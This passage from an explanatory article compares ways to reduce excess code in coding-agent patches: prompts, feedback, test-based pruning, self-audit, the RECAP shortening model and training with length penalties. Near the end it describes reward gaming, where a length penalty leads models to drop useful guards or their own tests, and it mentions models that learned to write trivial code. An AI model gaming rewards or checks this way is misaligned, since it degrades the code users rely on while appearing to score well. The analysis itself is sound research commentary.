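The anti-slop prompt had the larger effect on the code, cutting erosion by 34% to 57%. The two prompts raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1%. According to the table, the anti-slop prompt raised it by about 16% and the plan-first prompt by about 8%.

The anti-slop prompt's effect on correctness is harder to judge. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed 18 of the 196 stages instead of 29, but GPT-5.3 Codex passed no fewer than without it. A single early mistake could account for several of the eleven stages GPT-5.5 lost. Counting only the tests that were new at each stage, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 28.1% to 24.0%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 23.5% to 25.5%.

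With the plan-first prompt, all three models did slightly better on the features spelled out in the specification, but there were fewer stages at which they passed every test. The losses must have come from error handling, less obvious cases or features from earlier stages. An agent that tries to avoid extra checks may skip some that the hidden tests require, although Orlanski and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

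Neither prompt stopped quality from declining as the programs grew. It fell by an average of about 1.3 percentage points per stage, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better scores than it started with. Part of the reason may be that, from the second stage on, the anti-slop prompt directs the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages it from reorganizing old code. But the plan-first prompt calls for refactoring at every stage, and quality still declined.

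A rule included in every prompt can also go too far, as Anthropic's abandoned rule against comments did. Such a rule applies even where it does harm, while an instruction for one task can take the setting into account.

### Feedback on a draft

With feedback, a person or tool can point out a specific fault instead of listing faults that might occur. At Google, Tran and colleagues gave models targeted feedback on 50 C++ functions, and the warnings it addressed fell by 11.1%. This is a modest reduction, given that each function had to be generated again.

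A checker's report also draws attention only to the problems the checker is built to detect, and in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, repeated security reports led to over-engineered code. A report that listed duplicated blocks or classes used only once would address excess code more directly, but it would include the checker's false alarms.

### Letting the agent or its tests remove code

Automatic clean-up after the agent finishes has to work without the hidden tests, because nobody has those for a new bug. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* compares several such methods on SWE-bench Verified.

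Stopping the agent when its own tests first pass barely shrinks a patch, so the researchers also tried two ways of removing code afterwards. In the first, each model audited its own patch and dropped every block of changes it couldn't justify. The second, pruning, removes one piece of code at a time, reruns the tests that the agent can see and leaves the piece out if they still pass. The table counts a piece as unneeded if it failed the stronger check, which compares behaviour with the developers' version.

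| Method | Removed pieces that were unneeded | Unneeded pieces that it removed | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent audits its own patch | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning with both sets of tests removed 863 pieces from 2,495 patches. Only about 400 of those pieces were unneeded, and the removals broke roughly 270 working fixes. The audit, which covered more patches, removed about 800 unneeded pieces and broke at most about 120 fixes. The audit is the better choice for a user who wants working code, even though it misses nearly two-thirds of the excess.

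The audit also suggests that models can detect some of their own over-editing. They dropped 40.5% of the untested pieces that changed behaviour the developers had left alone, but only 14.7% of those that made the same change as the developers.

Most pruning mistakes involved behaviour that no visible test covered. Suppose a bug report says that `column_total` can't find the first column in files from Excel and also fails on files with semicolons. An agent fixes both problems but writes a test only for the Excel files. Every visible test still passes without the semicolon fix, so pruning removes it and `column_total` fails on files with semicolons again.

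Pruning applied to only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, because the others had no separate command for running the agent's tests or failed an initial check. It also needs a test run for each piece. The patches for the longer tasks in DeepSWE averaged 28 pieces, so pruning one could take 28 runs.

A tool could combine the methods by removing a piece of code only if the model can't justify it and the visible tests pass without it. This should break fewer fixes than pruning alone, but it would remove at most as much of the excess as the audit does, about a third. The study didn't test a combination.

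### A second model that shortens patches

Pruning and auditing can only delete code, so they don't help with repeated code when every copy is in use, like the seven flags in `forge`. Shortening such code requires rewriting it, which Luo and colleagues do with a second model.

Their tool, RECAP, takes the bug report, the relevant code and an agent's finished patch, and returns a shorter patch. In one example, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks for connection settings with a single loop. Luo and colleagues trained its underlying model, Qwen-3.5-27B, on 5,540 examples, mostly bloated patches paired with shorter versions. In 328 of them, the right answer was to leave the patch alone.

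They tried RECAP on patches from four repair systems. Excess here is how many more lines the patches changed than the developers' fixes did.

| System | Excess before | Excess after | Working fixes broken | Failed fixes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 18% | −10% | 27 | 31 |
| OpenHands | 127% | −3% | 19 | 23 |
| Moatless | 133% | 5% | 28 | 24 |
| SWE-agent | 691% | 25% | 19 | 43 |

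The average excess fell from 242% to 4%, or from 93% to −3% without SWE-agent.

Line counts overstate the benefit, because the agents' patches include tests and the developers' fixes don't. A patch as short as the developers' fix has little room for tests, so RECAP probably deletes many that a maintainer would want to keep. Learning from developers' patches without tests would have encouraged this.

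RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 fixes that had worked (7%) and repaired 121 that had failed. Luo and colleagues take the repairs as a sign that verbosity itself causes failures. The repairs could also come from a second attempt at the bug, since RECAP is given the bug report. It may also have memorized some of the developers' published fixes. A user whose patch already worked still faces a 7% chance of getting back a broken one.

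Luo and colleagues offer two safeguards. In the first, a model judges which patches are safe to shorten, which slightly reduced the number of broken fixes, to between 15 and 24 per system. The second keeps the original patch whenever the shorter one fails the tests. It broke no fixes, but only because RECAP could use the benchmark's tests, which a user with a new bug wouldn't have.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model, did much worse at the same job. When Luo and colleagues asked it to shorten the patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. Asking an agent to simplify its finished work is therefore riskier than asking for a small change at the start, at least without tests to catch the mistakes.

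### Training a model to make small edits

Instructions have to be repeated in every request, and clean-up adds a step to every task. Training could make small edits the default. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, using 4,141 programs with planted bugs, and compared four methods:

- Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the smallest repair for each program.
- Supervised training on selected answers uses the model's own attempts, keeping the three smallest of those that pass the tests.
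- Preference training shows the model pairs of its own working repairs and teaches it to favour the smallest over the largest.
- Reinforcement learning scores every one of the model's attempts at a repair.

The reward for reinforcement learning combines correctness and size:

```
working repair:  reward = 0.1 − excess
failed repair:   reward = −0.2
```

A working repair with no excess scores 0.1. A working repair with an excess of 0.3 scores −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess scores less than a failure.

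Zhu and colleagues then tested each version of the model on kinds of bug included in the training and on 20 kinds left out of it, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. They also measured general coding ability on LiveCodeBench, where the model scored 32.6% before this training.

| Training | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new kinds of bug | Excess, new kinds of bug | Change in LiveCodeBench score |
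|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Supervised on selected answers | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised training taught the model to undo particular kinds of bug rather than to edit carefully. The model failed on new kinds of bug more than half the time and lost much of its general ability. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance, with about half as much excess editing as preference training and no loss in general coding ability.

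The table doesn't include an untrained model's repair results, but a second experiment, with one bug per program, does. The untrained model passed 74.5% of those tasks with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it passed 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. Preference training reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but the pass rate dropped to 64.0%.

A reward based only on the size of the edit gave an excess of 0.070, slightly worse than the full reward. Adding a penalty for complexity raised the excess to 0.151, perhaps because complexity is too coarse a measure for repairs of one or two lines.

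The improvement also carried over to Java. On real bugs from Java projects, the model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 after training, while its pass rate hardly changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. These excess figures cover only the few bugs that the model could fix. The excess of a larger model with 14 billion parameters fell less, from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%.

One training run for the small model took only about three hours on eight GPUs. Training just a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged produced nearly all of the same gain, which suggests that the model was learning a preference more than a new skill.

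It is less clear whether this works for patches to whole projects. Luo and colleagues tried two existing methods that train models to make small repairs to single functions, and both solved between 49 and 102 fewer tasks than the repair systems they were compared with. Those methods use small models that write the patch from scratch, so the gap may come from the weaker models and not from the training for small edits.

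RECAP's own training shows a similar danger. After supervised training alone, the model shortened patches well but cut too much. An average of 276 tasks per system remained solved after its edits, fewer than the 293 with no training. Preference training, which contrasted the developers' patches with the model's own bad attempts, raised the average to 332.

The Microsoft researchers recommend removing untested code from example patches before training a model on them. But in their own results, about a third of the untested pieces matched the developers' version, so training on patches without those pieces would teach a model to leave out behaviour that the developers wanted. Filtering with the stronger check would avoid much of this.

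### What a penalty on length removes

A penalty on length penalizes useful and useless lines equally. Suppose a broken function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces two of them. A model makes the same fix and adds a 20-token check that stops the program with a clear message if the file lacks the requested column. The model's version has a distance of 22/120, or 0.183, from the broken function, which is 0.163 more than the known fix's distance. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, this repair scores about −0.06, and it would score 0.1 without the check.

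If the hidden tests need the check with probability p, a repair without it earns 0.1 − 0.3p on average, which is worse than the −0.06 earned with it only when p is above about 54%. With this penalty, a model learns to leave out a guard unless the tests are more likely than not to require it, however serious the failure would be. In a payments program, a missing column that produces a total of zero could be worth guarding against even if it happens only once a year.

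A length penalty can also make code harder to read. This version of the CSV function has two lines instead of six and returns the same total:

```python
def column_total(path, column):
    return sum(float(r[column]) for r in csv.DictReader(open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8")))
```

A reader has to read it from the inside out, and it no longer closes the file explicitly. Any score based on lines or tokens would rank it above the clearer version. The models in Kadam's review that learned to write trivial code are an extreme case of the same problem.

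A penalty on the length of the whole patch would also encourage a model to drop its tests first, because the benchmark's grading ignores them. Excluding test files from the penalty avoids this, as does penalizing only code whose removal changes nothing.

A developer can protect a needed check by writing a test for it before clean-up or training begins. If a test uses a file without the requested column and expects an error, pruning would keep the check, because the test fails without it. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, the repair without the check would get −0.2 and the longer one −0.06, so training would favour the longer repair.
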